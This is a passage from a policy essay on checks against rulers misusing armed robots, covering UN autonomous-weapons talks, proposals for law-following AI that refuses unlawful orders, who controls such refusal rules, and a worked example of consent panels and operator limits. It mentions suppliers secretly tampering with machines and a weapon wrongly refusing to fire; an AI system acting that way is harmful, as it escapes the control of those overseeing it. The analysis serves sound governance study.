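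Under the new mandate, a group of government experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Any state can block consensus, so Russia or the United States can still prevent a binding result. Other states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties.

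Even a strong protocol would probably not cover protests, because the convention excludes riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Designers could also try to build refusal into the machine. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, describes such an agent as one that would reject illegal actions even when they served the person it worked for. The proposal is modeled on the law governing people who act for others, such as employees. That law assumes that these people must obey the law themselves, which keeps their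 employers from profiting from crimes by delegating them. An AI agent that followed any instruction would break that assumption.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, extend the idea to the state. They think it essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before a government entrusts its powers to them. Forethought applies the same principle to weapons. It wants developers to train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and many independent groups to test it in a very wide range of scenarios before it is deployed.

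A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders would have advantages over a human operator. It would work instantly in an emergency, and a ruler could not sway it with threats or promotions. Testers could give it the same unlawful order a thousand times beforehand, which nobody can do with an army.

Soldiers differ, so some refuse and others may join them, but a thousand robots running the same software would probably all comply or all refuse, and one software update could change them all overnight. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers who rely on different AI developers. This would limit the damage if one supplier had secretly tampered with its machines, but it would do less against a government that could send only the machines that obeyed.

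The law is also often unclear when a machine would have to apply it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws turn on concepts such as intent, which do not apply straightforwardly to AI. Forethought admits that it is unclear how an AI system should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims. In Seoul, police officers had to judge Yoon's decree within hours, while the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on his conduct.

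Designers could make machines refuse whenever the law was in doubt, which would disrupt a lot of ordinary policing. They could instead make machines comply whenever the proper official certified the order, which is roughly what nuclear launch crews do. Under either rule, machines would still carry out lawful but cruel orders. A ruler who could change the law, by decree or through an obedient parliament, could also change which orders the machines refused.

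The field is young, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim they reached consensus.

Armed forces may not accept such machines. A weapon that wrongly refused to fire in battle could cost soldiers their lives, and an enemy might learn how to trigger the refusal. In a related objection prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the state, not its supplier, must control when a military model refuses, which version runs, and who gives final approval. They would use commercial models only as replaceable parts of a state-owned system, with people reviewing the model's output and approving any action with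 serious consequences. But if the government controls when the machine refuses, the officials whose orders it is supposed to refuse can change its rules.

Whoever writes the rules for when a machine refuses holds the veto. If a company writes them, managers whom nobody elected can stop an army, while a defense ministry can leave out the refusals that would restrain it. Legislatures write the law and courts interpret it, which is a good reason to have machines follow the law rather than a company's own values. But somebody still has to turn the law into software and install the updates. A court and a legislature could share the cryptographic keys that approve each update, so that neither the ministry nor the supplier could change the machines alone.

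### Forty robots at a protest

The designs have different weaknesses, which makes it worthwhile to combine them.

| Design | Can the ruler choose who consents? | Can officials drop it quietly? | Does it work in an emergency? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several officials | Usually, by appointing them | Yes, if it is only a policy | Yes | Their superiors |
| Shared cryptographic keys | Only if he appoints the holders | Only by altering the machines | If the holders are on call | The lock itself |
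| Cap on machines per operator | Yes, but he needs many operators | Yes, by waiver | Yes | Inspectors and operators |
| Ceiling on armed machines | Nobody has to consent | Only by hiding machines | Yes, using people | The legislature, through the budget |
| Approval by a court or parliament | Not quickly | Yes, by not asking | If approval can come afterwards | Courts, and enforcers who respect them |
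| Protected right to refuse | Yes, by choosing operators | Yes, by reassigning refusers | Yes | Courts, afterwards |
| Law-following machines | Only if he controls the software | Yes, by an update | Yes, if the law is clear | Whoever approves updates |

Suppose a country has 50 cities and a legal ceiling of 400 armed robots, and police want to use 40 of them to clear a square. The law has four other parts:

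- Every month a court draws twelve residents of each city by lot to be on call. The robots' weapons unlock only if nine of the twelve consent, and their votes stay secret.
- The panel meets by video, hears the police and a lawyer who speaks for the crowd, and votes two hours after the request. Its approval lasts three hours. If it refuses, the police cannot ask again about the same gathering for 48 hours.
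- Each operator controls at most two robots and must approve every shot. If he refuses, his robots stay idle for the rest of the operation, and nobody may punish him.
- If a gunman attacks, one senior officer can unlock two robots for 30 minutes without the panel. No more than two robots in the city may operate under this exception at once.

The panels would need 600 people on call at any time and 7,200 over a year. Paying each person on call $200 a day would cost about $44 million a year.

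Forty robots need 20 operators. Suppose the police need at least 30 robots to clear the square, so the operation fails if more than five operators refuse. The table uses the refusal rate q from the earlier model and assumes that each operator decides independently.

| Chance that the operation goes ahead | q = 0.02 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.35 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator for all 40 robots, asked once | 98% | 80% | 65% | 5% |
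| Nine of twelve panel members must consent | almost 100% | 79% | 35% | almost 0 |
| At most five of twenty operators may refuse | almost 100% | 80% | 25% | almost 0 |
| Both the panel and the operators | almost 100% | 64% | 9% | almost 0 |

The combined rule allows orders that almost nobody objects to and stops the most serious ones. It also blocks more than a third of the operations that 80% of people would support, and the police would complain about that with some justification.

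The ruler may be able to choose all twenty operators. If they are loyal enough never to refuse, only the panel can stop the operation, and at q = 0.35 the chance that it goes ahead rises from 9% to 35%. Without the ban on replacing operators, the police could find fifteen willing ones after asking roughly 23 people at q = 0.35. At q = 0.95 they would have to ask roughly 300, compared with roughly 20 if the law required only one operator for all the robots.

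The two-hour delay would have been long enough in Seoul, because a panel that received Yoon's request at 12:32 a.m. would have voted an hour and a half after the lawmakers did. He could have made the request days in advance, but then twelve strangers and a lawyer would have known about the plan, and any of them could have called a journalist.

The exception for gunmen is the easiest part to abuse, because the police could claim to have seen an armed man in the square. Allowing only two robots at once limits the damage, since otherwise twenty false reports would unlock all forty. The police could also mislead the panel by showing it selected video, although the crowd's lawyer could show footage from the protesters' phones.

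Other failures are harder to prevent. Engineers could remove the locks if they had a few weeks to prepare. The police could attach explosives to ordinary delivery drones, which might not count toward a ceiling on armed robots. The president could suspend the law by decree, and the check would then depend on whether the court, the engineers and the operators treated the decree as valid. In a country whose ruler already controls the courts, the monthly draw would offer no protection.

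The president could also leave the robots in storage and send 2,000 soldiers to clear the square. The law does not prevent this, but he would again depend on people who can refuse.
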